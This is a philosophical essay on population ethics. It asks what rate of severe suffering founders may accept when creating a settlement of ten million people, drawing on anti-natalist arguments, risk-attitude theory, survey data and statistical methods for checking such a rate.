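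Compensation works slightly better. Nozick's definition cannot apply, because it requires returning the victim to where he would have been without the act, and without the act the settler would not have existed. The founders could still set aside money for treatment and care. Shiffrin's main aim was to show that children who suffer serious harms may have grounds to sue their parents, and settlers could have a similar claim on a fund. If treatment made a settler's life clearly worth living, she might no longer count as a case of severe suffering. The fund would then lower the suffering rate, and the founders would have to justify only the cases it could not help.

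### Russian roulette

Philosophers who debate whether it is wrong to have children have had to judge risks without a baseline or consent. Magnusson shows that the arguments from risk all start with a rule about when it is wrong to impose a risk on others, then claim that creating a child breaks it. Whether such a rule is plausible depends on how bad and how probable the harm is, and on the reason for taking the risk. Magnusson examines three rules, all about catastrophic harm.

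The South African philosopher David Benatar compares having a child to Russian roulette with the gun pointed at the child. This suggests the rule that nobody may impose a high risk of catastrophic harm on another person without consent. Magnusson replies that even this rule may have exceptions, since a surgeon may perform a very dangerous operation on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die. But his main objection is that the comparison exaggerates the danger. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has about a 17 per cent chance of firing, and most parents can reasonably expect their child's chance of a life not worth having to be far lower.

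Benatar answers that people judge life too favourably. They remember good experiences more easily than bad ones, get used to misfortune and compare themselves with others who are no better off. Magnusson objects that this answer abandons the argument from risk, which was meant for readers who do not already believe that nearly all lives are bad. The answer also does not show how likely the worst lives are. On Magnusson's view, the rule forbids having children only where a terrible life is unusually likely, for example because of war, famine or a severe inherited condition.

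This rule sets an upper limit on the risk the founders may impose but leaves its value undefined. If "highly probable" meant one in six, they could create ten million people and expect nearly 1.7 million terrible lives. Their own rate is about 170,000 times lower than the risk from the revolver.

Benatar's best-known argument does not depend on risk. Its central claim, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* explains, is that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Someone who is never created avoids all pain and is deprived of nothing, so on this view existence is always a harm, however happy the life. All ten million settlers would be harmed by being created, and a limit on the share who suffer severely would not address that harm.

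Benatar supports the claim with common judgements. Most people think it wrong to create a miserable child but do not think they must create a happy one, and people do not grieve for the missing inhabitants of an empty planet. But these judgements have other explanations. Thaddeus Metz suggests that the absence of pain is merely not bad, just as the absence of pleasure is not good, so the two are symmetrical. David DeGrazia points out that duties not to harm may be stronger than duties to benefit, and that people have a claim to decide whether to have children. DeGrazia's explanation fits the same judgements and can allow creating people at some risk.

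### No catastrophe at any probability

In 2004 the Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry argued for a stricter rule forbidding any risk of catastrophic harm, however small. In his argument, not having a child has a value of zero for the potential child, while having one could have a positive, zero or negative value. He thought it rational to avoid the worst possible result, so potential parents should not have children. Under this rule, any risk limit above zero would be too high for the settlement.

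The reasoning follows the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The political philosopher John Rawls used it in a thought experiment where people choose their society's institutions without knowing what position they will hold. Magnusson points out that these people also don't know the probabilities. If they knew that their chance of ending up in the worst position was tiny, they might accept that risk for the sake of the better positions. Parents have some idea of the probabilities, and so do founders who can estimate a suffering rate.

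Häyry also claimed that taking the gamble of having a child is immoral even if it is rational, because the child bears the loss. Magnusson again replies that, by this reasoning, driving and flying would also be wrong, yet people accept them because the benefits are large and disaster is unlikely.

In *If You Must Give Them a Gift*, Häyry (2024) concedes that his earlier conclusion was "perhaps" too categorical. In his example, you own a sealed box that probably contains jewellery but may contain explosives. You can keep it shut for ever or give it to a stranger, who is bound to open it. He admits that giving it away could be rational if the stranger were in desperate need. But a person who doesn't exist needs nothing, so this exception does not help the founders.

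Häyry now presents his extreme caution as his own attitude and leaves other people to apply theirs. He advises worried couples to ask themselves what quality of life would be too low for their child, and how likely it would have to be before they decided against having one. Some would decide against it if such a life were merely possible, others only if it were reasonably probable. This advice suits a couple better than the founders of a settlement, because a child may well share its parents' outlook, while ten million settlers will vary widely in their attitudes to risk and some will be as cautious as Häyry.

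### Only for the person's essential interests

Magnusson's third rule comes from Shiffrin's distinction between preventing harm and giving what she calls a pure benefit. A passer-by is allowed to break a trapped man's arm, without his consent, while dragging him out of a car that is about to explode. Suppose instead that a millionaire wants to help the inhabitants of an island, who are already comfortably off, and can do it only by dropping gold cubes worth $1 million each from his jet. One cube breaks a woman's arm. She may be better off overall, but he had no right to drop it, because he was not saving her from anything worse. Shiffrin thinks creating a child is more like dropping the gold. She concludes that something about it is wrong even when the child is happy, but not that it is always wrong all things considered.

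The rule that Magnusson builds on this forbids imposing a risk of catastrophic harm on people without their consent unless the risk is necessary to advance their essential interests. These interests include staying alive, minimal health, freedom from extreme pain and basic material security. A risk is necessary if the person would certainly be worse off in these respects without it. Nobody is worse off for not having been created, so creating someone can never meet this condition.

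This rule applies to the founders even if the probability of harm is low. Magnusson's button, for example, has a one-in-ten-billion chance of giving a stranger a shock, 10,000 times lower than the founders' one in a million, yet nobody should press it for no reason. Radiation regulators apply the same reasoning when they reject a doll with radioactive glowing eyes. A limit on probability sets how much risk the founders may impose once they have a good enough reason, but the dispute is about whether they have one.

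Magnusson thinks this rule offers anti-natalists their best hope, but he doubts that it is true. If a live grenade comes through a window during a battle, the person inside may throw it back into the street to save her family, even though this endangers others. So protecting some people's essential interests can sometimes justify putting others at risk. He suggests that parents could use this exception if the lives of people who already exist would lose much of their value without later generations. They could then justify creating the minimum number of children needed to keep humanity going. The exception would justify creating a certain number of people, but it would not set a tolerable rate of suffering. If ten thousand settlers were enough to secure what existing people need, it would not justify creating the other 9,990,000 in a settlement of ten million.

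His other example is Aurora, a gifted child whose parents put her through years of rigorous musical training. The training could leave her isolated and miserable, but she becomes a happy and successful pianist. Her essential interests did not require it, and her parents had to decide before she could consent. If they acted permissibly, people may sometimes impose a serious risk for a pure benefit. But the example is weaker than it looks, because a miserable childhood at the piano is unlikely to put the value of a whole life in doubt. Attentive parents can also stop the lessons, while the founders cannot undo a settler's existence when it starts to go wrong.

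In the doctoral thesis *Dicing with life*, Narayanan (2026) argues that almost all procreation is immoral because it imposes a significant risk without consent or a sufficiently compelling reason. An acceptable-risk limit borrowed from safety regulation addresses only the size of the risk, not the lack of consent or of a compelling reason.

### Vance's virus

Vance tries to show that existing people would not tolerate the risks that parents impose on children. He imagines a world where everyone drops dead at 40, and Barry, an amateur scientist, creates a contagious virus that extends human life by 80 years on average. The virus is decaying too fast for Barry to ask anybody, so he releases it at an airport. He knows that a quarter of humanity, about two billion people, will suffer something horrific, such as multiple sclerosis, debilitating pain or a disposition to become a murderer. Vance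 expects many readers to condemn Barry, and argues that parents do much the same, since they also give someone about 80 years of life with at least a 25 per cent chance of something horrific.

The earlier cases show a weakness in this comparison. Barry's victims have a baseline, which is death at 40. By Vance's account most of them still gain overall, so an ex ante contractualist like Frick could well conclude that the virus improves everyone's prospects and that Barry acted permissibly. Readers who condemn him are probably objecting instead that one man has altered the bodies of eight billion people who had a right to refuse. That objection does not apply to parents, who do not alter the body of anyone who already exists.

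Vance thinks the difference makes procreation harder to justify, because Barry saves people from an early death whereas parents only confer a pure benefit. That follows if Shiffrin is right about pure benefits. But the other difference makes procreation easier to justify, and we can't tell from a verdict on Barry which difference is more important.

If only one person in a million reacted badly to Barry's virus, it would ruin about 8,000 lives and give everyone else 80 more years. Many people would still object that he had no authority to release it, but far fewer would say that the risk was too high. Vance accepts that people may impose a negligible risk of severe harm for the sake of a large benefit, so the argument condemns procreation at present rates of severe harm, but not at every rate.

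Vance also offers an argument for readers who remain unsure. If a junkyard worker about to crush a car thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a child has just climbed in, he should leave the car alone. More generally, if it is unclear whether an act is permissible but clear that refraining is, one should refrain. Vance takes it as relatively uncontroversial that refraining from having children is permissible. That may be true for a couple, but a growth-oriented person who regards millions of missing good lives as a great loss would not grant that it is clearly permissible for the founders to do nothing.

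### The case for creating people at some risk

*Against Anti-natalism*, a short essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that something can benefit a person without making them better off than they would otherwise have been. Deliberately creating someone who would endure nothing but suffering would plainly be bad for that person, even though they would otherwise never have existed. The essay calls this an existential harm. It argues that anyone who accepts such harms has no principled reason to reject existential benefits, so a happy life is good for the person who lives it.

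The essay tests the opposite view with a parody argument that there is no reason to avoid creating miserable people, because if they never existed, nobody would enjoy the relief. This is the same reasoning as the common claim that there is no reason to create happy people, because if they never existed, nobody would miss the joy. Most people reject the parody at once. Benatar would answer that pain and pleasure do differ here, but he then has to defend his asymmetry without treating it as obvious.

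This argument removes the problem of the missing baseline, but if the happy settlers receive an existential benefit, the ten victims may receive an existential harm. The founders then have to explain why benefits to some people justify a harm to others, which is the problem Jeb raised. Frick answered that each person's own gains and losses could be weighed before anyone knew the outcome, but it is unclear whether the settlers can use this answer.

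The essay compares parents with paramedics who stitch up an unconscious patient on the assumption that he will thank them later. It describes the refusal to presume consent as a kind of pathological aversion to risk. The comparison is only partly fair, because the paramedics are preventing a death, like the man who pulls the driver from the car and unlike the millionaire. Häyry gives a reason to doubt that all rational people would be grateful. He imagines a trustworthy being who offers to end his consciousness while a double carries on his life unnoticed, so that nobody grieves. He says he would accept, although he describes his life as relatively good. He thinks most people would refuse, but if even a few agree with him, the founders cannot presume everyone's consent.

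Rivka Weinberg's *The Risk of a Lifetime* (2015) gives the fullest contractualist case for permitting procreation. She treats the question as one of fairness between people as children and people as parents. Everybody has had the risks of life imposed on them as a child, and most people also want to be free to have children. Under her principle of procreative balance, parents may impose a risk on a child if it would not be irrational for them to accept the same risk as a condition of their own birth, in exchange for permission to have children under those conditions. The test assumes that the person will exist, so it does not require comparing life with never existing. Weinberg also requires parents to want to raise, love and nurture the child. According to Vance, she thinks most informed and competent people seem to regard life "as a reasonable risk".

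At one in a million, the founders would easily pass the test of balance, since hardly anyone would think it irrational to accept such a small chance of a terrible life. They might also pass at a much higher rate. But the settlers who suffer most would benefit least from the bargain, because someone in constant agony may never be able to use her permission to have children. The founders would also have trouble meeting the requirement about motives, because they plan to create ten million people whom they will never meet. They would have to arrange for others to love and raise each child, or find a substitute for that requirement.

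The comparison with driving is a good answer to Häyry's ban on all risk, since it supports the same conclusion that some risk of catastrophe is permissible, but it does not show how much. If the founders took the 1.3 per cent of Americans who die in traffic collisions as the tolerable level of catastrophe, they could allow 130,000 lives of severe suffering among ten million. But drivers, passengers and most pedestrians use the roads, and they can campaign for lower speed limits, which people who do not yet exist cannot do.

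### Asking what the settlers would accept

The founders might hope to get a number from the settlers' likely attitudes to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that anyone who decides for another person should use that person's attitude, if it is known, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude within reason. In her theory, people may rationally give extra weight to bad outcomes. For a gamble that yields a good outcome $g$ with probability $p$ and a bad outcome $b$ otherwise, the value is

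$$b + r(p)\,(g-b)$$

where $r$ expresses the person's attitude to risk. If $r(p)=p$, this is the ordinary expected value. If $r(p)=p^2$, the person is cautious and counts the worse half of the possibilities three times as heavily as the better half. Buchak thinks that five times is close to the limit of what is reasonable.

Suppose a good life is worth 1 to a settler, a terrible life $-L$, and never existing 0. If the risk of a terrible life is one in a million, a settler who goes by expected value would accept being created unless $L$ exceeded about a million. That threshold falls to about 500,000 with $r(p)=p^2$, and to about 390,000 with a curve of the same type at Buchak's limit. So even very cautious settlers would accept the founders' rate unless they thought a terrible life was hundreds of thousands of times as bad as a good life is good.

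Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that this kind of reasoning fails when the decision affects who exists. He begins with a fixed population. In the working-paper version (Mogensen 2022), two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, can either each have a welfare of 5 for certain or face a coin flip that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. The flip guarantees a higher total, 11 instead of 10. But if both are cautious and weight a probability $p$ of the better outcome as $p^2$, the flip is worth only 2.75 to each, so both would refuse it. Respecting their attitudes therefore means working out how much each person's prospects are worth to them before adding up the values.

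Richard Pettigrew disagrees. He thinks decision-makers owe the people affected a justification only for their attitude to risk, which they may then apply to total welfare. On this approach, he argues, caution on behalf of future people could lead someone who wants to maximise total welfare to favour human extinction, because survival might go terribly wrong. Mogensen replies that it is hard to see how flipping the coin respects two people who would both rather not risk it.

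Adding up prospects person by person works only if each person has prospects. If Afryea exists only in some outcomes, she has no level of welfare in the others, so the value of the whole gamble to her is undefined. Setting her welfare at zero in those other outcomes, as the calculation for the settlers did, would fix this. Mogensen finds that incredible, because he thinks people who never exist have no level of welfare, just as logic has no temperature. Some philosophers accept zero, so the calculation works for them. Another option is to count only people who are certain to exist, but that excludes the settlers' interests from the decision about the settlement.

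The remaining proposal is to calculate each person's prospects assuming a particular population exists, add them up, and then apply the cautious attitude to the uncertainty over which population will exist. Mogensen tests this proposal on a gamble with three equally likely outcomes.

| Person | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Never exists | 0 | 10 |
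| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Never exists |

Each outcome has a different population, with total welfare of 4, 10 and 10. Under the risk attitude $p^2$, the gamble is worth $4+(2/3)^2\times 6$, or 6.67. Suppose Csaba also exists in outcome 3, with a welfare of 1. Nobody else's welfare changes, so this ought not to make the gamble worse. But outcomes 2 and 3 now contain the same three people, and the rule has to treat them as one population with uncertain prospects. It therefore applies risk aversion a second time, to the uncertainty over who gets what, and the combined value of the two outcomes drops from 10 to 5.25. Adding a life worth living has lowered the value of the whole gamble from 6.67 to 4.56.

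Mogensen concludes that he knows of no principle that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies, though he has not proved that none exists. His argument does not count against maximising expected total welfare, since that total is well defined however many people there are. But it weakens the claim that founders may impose a risk because the settlers would have agreed to it.

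### What is left of the regulators' reasons

The duty to reduce risk is least affected by the fact that the decision creates the people at risk, because it requires only a comparison between ways of building the settlement. Parfit's wider principle allows that comparison even when different designs would produce different people, so the founders must still pay for a precaution that would spare five victims at reasonable cost.

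HSE's focus on the most exposed person also still applies, because the settlers can be compared with one another. Those with the inherited disease cannot claim that they would otherwise have fared better, but they can point out that the founders gave the others much safer lives.

The principle that a risky activity needs a justification still applies, but the founders may be unable to satisfy it. Someone who thinks people can benefit from being created can point to the good lives. Someone who accepts Shiffrin's distinction will say that pure benefits do not justify the risk, and will look for a vital need of people who already exist.

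HSE's figures can't supply a limit here, because they are based on risks that people already run, and settlers run none before the founders decide. Weinberg's test and the calculation with $L$ give a maximum rate only once someone has decided how bad a terrible life is compared with how good an ordinary one is. At ordinary expected value, that judgement sets the same maximum rates as the trade-off ratio did in the ALARP test, down to zero.

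## Agreeing on a rate between parties with opposed values

A growth-oriented founder and a suffering-focused critic will probably never agree on how bad a terrible life is compared with a good one. They might still agree on a suffering rate, for different reasons, if each knows what the rate commits them to.

### What a rate implies about good and terrible lives

If a good life counts as +1 and a life of severe suffering as $-k$, where $k$ is a person's trade-off ratio, a population is good on balance only if its suffering rate is below $1/(1+k)$. The ALARP test gave the same ceiling when the founders were excused from abstaining if it would lose more than it gained, by any margin.

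A rate of one in a million is therefore acceptable to people whose ratio is below about a million, though only barely to some of them. For someone with a ratio of 100,000, the ten terrible lives cancel out a million good ones, leaving about nine million. With a ratio of 900,000, only about one million remain. With a ratio of ten million, the ten terrible lives outweigh all the good ones ten times over. Someone who believes that no number of good lives can outweigh a terrible one could accept only a rate of zero.

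People can agree to a rate that does not match their own ratio, meaning the number of good lives they think it takes to offset one terrible life. The mismatch measures what they concede. Someone with a ratio of three thinks that a settlement of ten million people where one life in a thousand is terrible would still be worth 9.96 million good lives. By agreeing to one in a million, that person gives up the right to create that settlement. Someone with a ratio of ten million who agrees to the same rate accepts what they see as a loss of 90 million good lives.

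The ratio also depends on how good the good lives are. If the settlers were ten times happier than the people someone had in mind when choosing $k$, the ratio would fall to a tenth and the highest permitted rate would rise about tenfold. A founder could therefore argue for raising the ceiling as technology improves. But Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, points out that suffering could also become more intense, for example if new kinds of beings had a greater capacity for it. That would raise the ratio again.

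### Mogensen's argument for an unlimited ratio

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows that an unlimited ratio follows from claims that many people find plausible. He does not endorse this conclusion, and he asks which claim a critic should give up.

Two of the claims concern lives that are not worth living:

- Some number of lives of unrelieved agony, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
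- However many excellent lives someone adds to a population, adding enough lives that fall just short of being worth living makes the whole addition a change for the worse.

The argument also needs three principles for ranking populations. Of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other (completeness). If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity). People unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking (separability).

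If one tortured life were no worse than a billion barely bad ones, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion billion barely bad ones. That contradicts the claim about agony, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives. In a settlement with 9,999,999 good lives and one tortured life, some number of barely bad lives, perhaps a trillion, would outweigh the good ones. The tortured life is worse than that trillion, so it also outweighs the good lives, however many there are.

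The main problem with accepting this is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, since any long future will almost certainly contain at least one such life. Mogensen offers two reasons to find this less troubling. A ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine what anyone ought to do, and the torture that counts could be so severe that perhaps nobody will ever experience it.

The second point helps the founders. Severe suffering puts the value of a life in doubt, but Mogensen's tortured life is far worse than that. Someone convinced by the argument could insist on a rate of zero for lives of torture and still accept a positive rate for less extreme severe suffering. The founders could aim for zero at the worst level, but they could not guarantee it.

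Mogensen thinks rejecting the ranking principles is a poor way to resist the argument. He cannot take giving up transitivity seriously. Without separability, the case for having a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Giving up completeness is more reasonable, but it still leaves the weaker conclusion that some number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones. If that number is ten billion, a rate of one tortured life in a million reaches it in a population of 10¹⁶. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people, and keeping the victims among them under ten billion would require a rate below 1 in 10¹⁸. People who accept the weaker conclusion have more reason to cap the number of victims than to cap the rate.

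A critic can reject the claim about agony by accepting that enough barely bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of torture. The total view implies this, and philosophers usually count that implication as an objection to the view. Mogensen suggests that his argument is a reason to find the implication less objectionable.

The remaining option is to say that some lives are so good that they make up for any number of barely bad ones. One such theory gives each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. It compares two populations by their trivial scores only if their deep scores are equal. Barely bad lives lose only trivial points, so no number of them can outweigh a good life. A terrible life loses deep points, but enough good lives can make up for that loss, so the trade-off ratio between good and terrible lives is finite.

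This last choice matters for any settlement that keeps animals, because the animals are also part of the created population. Americans raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and Mogensen thinks that if those chickens' lives are not worth living, they may be only barely bad. At the same rate per person, ten million settlers would raise about 300 million chickens a year. If barely bad lives can always outweigh good ones, the chickens alone could make the settlement a mistake.

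### The case for a finite ratio

Growth-oriented people have another reason to prefer a finite ratio, besides the conclusion about extinction. If no number of good lives can balance a tortured one, it is hard to see how any probability of torture could be small enough to ignore. The founders might have to abandon ten million people because of a one-in-a-trillion chance that one of them would be tortured. Mogensen mentions this type of objection, which the philosopher Michael Huemer has pressed, but sets it aside because it also applies to one of his own premises. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a suffering-focused research group, responds to the point about extinction by arguing that views which let happiness offset suffering lead to similar choices, often worse ones.

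In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child in a locked room, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. The story seems to support an unlimited ratio, but Mogensen doubts that readers who sympathise with those who leave are judging that no amount of happiness could outweigh the child's suffering. Leaving does the child no good, so he thinks it makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong. His reaction changes when he imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and that the city does not benefit from her pain. The settlement is closer to this second version, because the other settlers would be no less happy if the ten victims were well.

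For the growth-oriented party, the greatest loss from an unlimited ratio is the good lives it rules out. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* that if value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible. People with this view would lose almost all possible value if a ceiling stopped expansion, but very little if it only made expansion safer. On some suffering-focused views, the same expansion is a catastrophe, and the best outcome may be to leave most of the reachable universe as a nature reserve.

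Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider how much harm a tiny share of bad lives could do. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve. Suppose the value of good things has an upper limit, and a hundred billion happy people around a single star would get halfway to it. Suppose also that bad things count just as heavily on a separate scale. A civilisation that filled all 10²² stars within reach, with one part in 10²² bad, would contain one star system of misery. That misery would cancel more than half the value of everything good, so the future would not be mostly great. At one part in a million, there would be 10¹⁶ bad star systems.

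If people subtract the bad from the good before applying the upper limit, a future with a significant share of bad lives can still be mostly great. But on this method, adding one happy star system makes a universe mostly great even if it contains a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to balance them. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this strange. Neither method gives the founders a tolerable rate, because a future that falls short of mostly great may still be far better than none. The comparison shows, however, that a party's position on small rates can depend on how it adds up lives, even if it counts good and bad equally.

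### Surveys of trade-off ratios

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. Participants said what percentage of people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. The average answer was 76 per cent. In a later version, the feelings were mild and participants had to accept that the happiness and unhappiness were equally intense. The average fell to 62 per cent, and the most common answer was 51.

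Two smaller studies asked people whether they would press a button. In a pilot by the same team, the button would create a new world, and participants typically said it would need 100 happy people for each one who suffered. Caviola and colleagues also describe an older pilot by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, in which the button would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All 14 participants refused to press it, and all but one said that no number of people would change their mind.

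The table shows these answers as suffering rates, calculated with the formula above. The first two samples include people who answered a parallel question about the happy and unhappy parts of a single life.

| Question | Sample | Happy people needed for each unhappy one | Highest rate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a world of mild feelings better than none? | 278 | 1.6 | 38 per cent |
| Is a world of extreme feelings better than none? | 474 | 3.1 | 24 per cent |
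| Would you press a button to create the world? | 172 | 100 | 1 in 101 |
| Would you press a button that causes one person pain? | 14 | No number, for all but one | Zero |

People seem to be much stricter when they have to act than when they only judge, and the founders would have to act. But the surveys also differ in their wording and in how long the suffering lasts, so responsibility may not explain the whole difference. Even the ratio of 100 allows a rate about 10,000 times higher than one in a million. Respondents to the main survey could hardly have given an answer as strict as the founders' limit, because the lowest possible rate above zero in a world of 1,000 people is one in a thousand.

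The answers also depend on the question asked. When Caviola and colleagues asked about adding one very happy or one very unhappy person to a world, participants thought adding the happy person was as good as adding the unhappy person was bad, which suggests a ratio of one. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the study in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence in that result and expects people's views to depend on which populations they can choose between.

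Population size matters too. In another of the team's studies, 789 people compared civilisations that differed only in size. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but preferred one billion to ten billion. Their preference for smaller unhappy populations grew stronger with size. On this view, the trade-off ratio rises as the population grows, so the ceiling has to fall. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* predicts that the pattern will continue at far larger scales, but nobody asked participants about those, and worries about overcrowding may explain part of the pattern. The same article cites a survey of 99 people in which about 45 per cent would not accept a minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years.

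In *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, Contestabile (2022) applied weights between 1.5 and 3 to a worldwide poll in which people rated their lives from 0 to 10. The average rating was 5.3, but suffering made up 58.6 per cent of the weighted total. The present world can therefore be unacceptable at a ratio as low as three if everyone who rates their life below 5 counts as suffering. If only severe suffering counts, which is a much narrower definition, the same ratio would allow almost any population.

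### Why opposed parties might sign

Whether the suffering-focused party has reason to sign depends on what would happen if it didn't. If it can stop the settlement, it will. Suppose instead that the founders might go ahead without an agreement and ruin one life in a thousand, or 10,000 in all. An agreement at one in a million would make the settlement certain but limit the expected number of victims to ten. Someone who wants as few victims as possible should sign if the chance that the founders would go ahead without an agreement is above one in a thousand.

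The founders may gain as well. Suppose that after paying for prevention, they can afford only nine million settlers. With a ratio of three, they lose about a tenth of the settlement's value, but with a ratio of 100, the smaller and safer settlement is slightly better even by their own standards. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes such bargains as moral trade, which works best when each side cares most about something the other can provide with little sacrifice.

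The same essay warns about threats. If the suffering-focused party signs only because it fears an unregulated settlement, the founders have a motive to make that settlement look as bad as possible. The parties would therefore need an outside authority able to forbid the unregulated settlement, but an authority that strong might also forbid the regulated one.

### Terms of a possible agreement

An agreement built from the regulators' practices might have four terms.

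1. The founders may create people only if they expect no more than one life in a million to contain severe suffering.
2. Below that ceiling, they must still take every precaution that costs up to ten times the value of the harm it prevents.
3. The permission expires after 20 years unless both parties renew it.
4. If the rate passes the ceiling, the founders stop creating people until they have found and removed the cause.

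The ceiling lets the founders build and gives the suffering-focused party a firm limit, but that party must concede that some victims are tolerable. Its strongest complaint is that a rate doesn't limit the total number of victims, and would allow a billion among 10¹⁵ people. The parties could respond with the square root rule, but the number of victims would still rise with the population, which a person with an unlimited ratio would reject. A fixed cap on victims would address the complaint better, but growth-oriented people would object that it eventually stops all expansion.

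The founders object that a ceiling this close to zero is a ban. The American suicide rate alone is 16,000 times the limit, so a ceiling of one in a million may be impossible to meet. *Convergence and Compromise* warns that majorities can ban what a minority values highly and they do not, and a majority could do that here by setting a ceiling it knew nobody could meet. A ceiling that began at one in a thousand and became stricter on a fixed schedule would let the founders start, but it would allow 10,000 victims among the first ten million people. An unregulated settlement of the same size that matched the American suicide rate would ruin 160,000 lives. Someone who wants as few victims as possible should therefore accept the looser ceiling only if the chance of that settlement is above about 6 per cent.

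The duty to reduce the rate below the ceiling matters most if the ceiling is loose. It puts steady pressure on the founders, as the suffering-focused party wants, and the founders pay for the reductions but get a definite point at which they may stop spending. The founders would refuse if abstaining counted as a precaution, so the suffering-focused party would have to drop that option and accept a monetary value for preventing agony. Many of its members would refuse to do either. Both sides could more easily agree on measures that they want anyway. Knutsson says that preventing the worst global conflicts and improving political institutions make sense both for people who want to create value and for people who want to prevent suffering.

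A review date helps parties who disagree about the facts. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* distinguishes the ratio of good to bad that someone finds acceptable from the ratio they expect in the future. Twenty years of evidence might settle a dispute about what to expect, though probably not one about what is acceptable. British regulators likewise keep tolerable risks under review. But each renewal would give the suffering-focused party a veto, and the founders may not want to invest in a settlement that could lose its permission. The suffering-focused party might also object that a review comes too late for people who already exist and are suffering.

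The halt costs the founders most, because it would take effect after they had spent the money. It works only if they create people in stages, since nothing remains to halt once all ten million exist. If the first stage had 100,000 settlers, a single case of severe suffering would put the observed rate at ten times the ceiling, so the parties would also have to agree on how much evidence should trigger a halt. A harder question is whether the halt should also cover the settlers, who will want children of their own. If it did, it would forbid families to have children because of other people's misfortunes, which many people on both sides would find intolerable. If it covered only the founders, each new generation of ten million would include another 10,000 victims at a rate of one in a thousand.

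Some people would refuse to sign on any terms. Knutsson holds that it is always wrong to try to increase happiness at the cost of more suffering, including by enabling more beings to exist. On that view, signing the agreement would be wrong even if it led to fewer victims. His position resembles that of the citizens who walk away from Omelas, but someone who refuses to sign could still press the founders for a lower rate and report any breach of the ceiling.

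## Checking whether the rate has been met

The agreement sets a ceiling of one life in a million and calls for a halt if the rate passes it, but neither is much use unless somebody can find out the rate.

### Three million lives without a case

Suppose the founders have followed $n$ settlers from birth to death and found no case of severe suffering. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-r)^n$, which is close to $e^{-rn}$. That chance drops to 5 per cent when $rn$ reaches about 3. The founders can therefore be 95 per cent confident that

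$$r < \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the rate is below one in a million, they need about three million complete lives without a single case.

Even a settlement that keeps well within the ceiling would often fail this test. If the true rate were one in two million, three million lives would contain 1.5 cases on average, and the chance of finding none would be only 22 per cent. The founders can allow for a few cases by following more lives, about 4.7 million if they find one case and about 9.2 million if they find four. In a settlement of ten million, they could claim 95 per cent confidence only with four cases or fewer. If they found ten, the number expected at the ceiling, the true rate could be as high as 1.7 in a million.

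They would also have to wait until a life is over to count it as free of severe suffering, which can begin at 75. The oldest settlers will be only 20 when the agreement comes up for renewal after 20 years.

High rates are much easier to detect than low ones. If the settlement matched the American suicide rate of 1.6 per cent, about one in every 62 complete lives would end in suicide. To establish a ceiling of one in a thousand, 3,000 complete lives without a case would be enough. The parties could therefore check a high ceiling generations before a low one, which favours starting with a high ceiling and lowering it as evidence builds up.

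The same arithmetic helps decide how many cases should trigger a halt. The next table assumes a first stage of 100,000 settlers whose lives are complete.

| True rate | Chance of at least one case | Chance of at least two cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (the ceiling) | 10 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |

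Halting after one case would wrongly stop one in ten settlements exactly at the ceiling. Halting after two would almost never do that, but it would miss about three quarters of settlements with ten times the permitted rate. The suffering-focused party would presumably want the first rule and the founders the second.

All these figures are based on the assumptions that cases are independent and that the first settlers resemble the later ones. If the founders picked the healthiest 100,000 people to go first, they could learn nothing from a clean record about the group with the inherited disease.

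### False alarms

The example so far assumes that the founders identify every case without error. Suppose instead that they interview all ten million settlers, and that the interview catches nine in ten true cases but wrongly flags one healthy person in a thousand. If there are ten true cases, the interview will flag nine of them and about 10,000 healthy people, so a flagged person has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a case. The founders would record a rate of about one in a thousand whether the true rate was one in a million or zero.

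A second examination would reduce the number of false alarms. If a doctor saw everyone the interview had flagged and wrongly confirmed one healthy person in a hundred, about 100 false alarms would remain, and a third examination of the same quality would leave about one. But this works only if the errors in each examination are unrelated, and a settler who exaggerates in one interview may well exaggerate in the next.

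Missed cases cause the opposite error. If the interview catches only half of all cases, a clean record has to cover six million lives instead of three million. Measuring the share an interview misses requires a better test to compare it with. The interview probably misses some of the people who are worst off, such as infants, people with advanced dementia and people held prisoner by a violent relative, because they cannot or dare not describe their condition.

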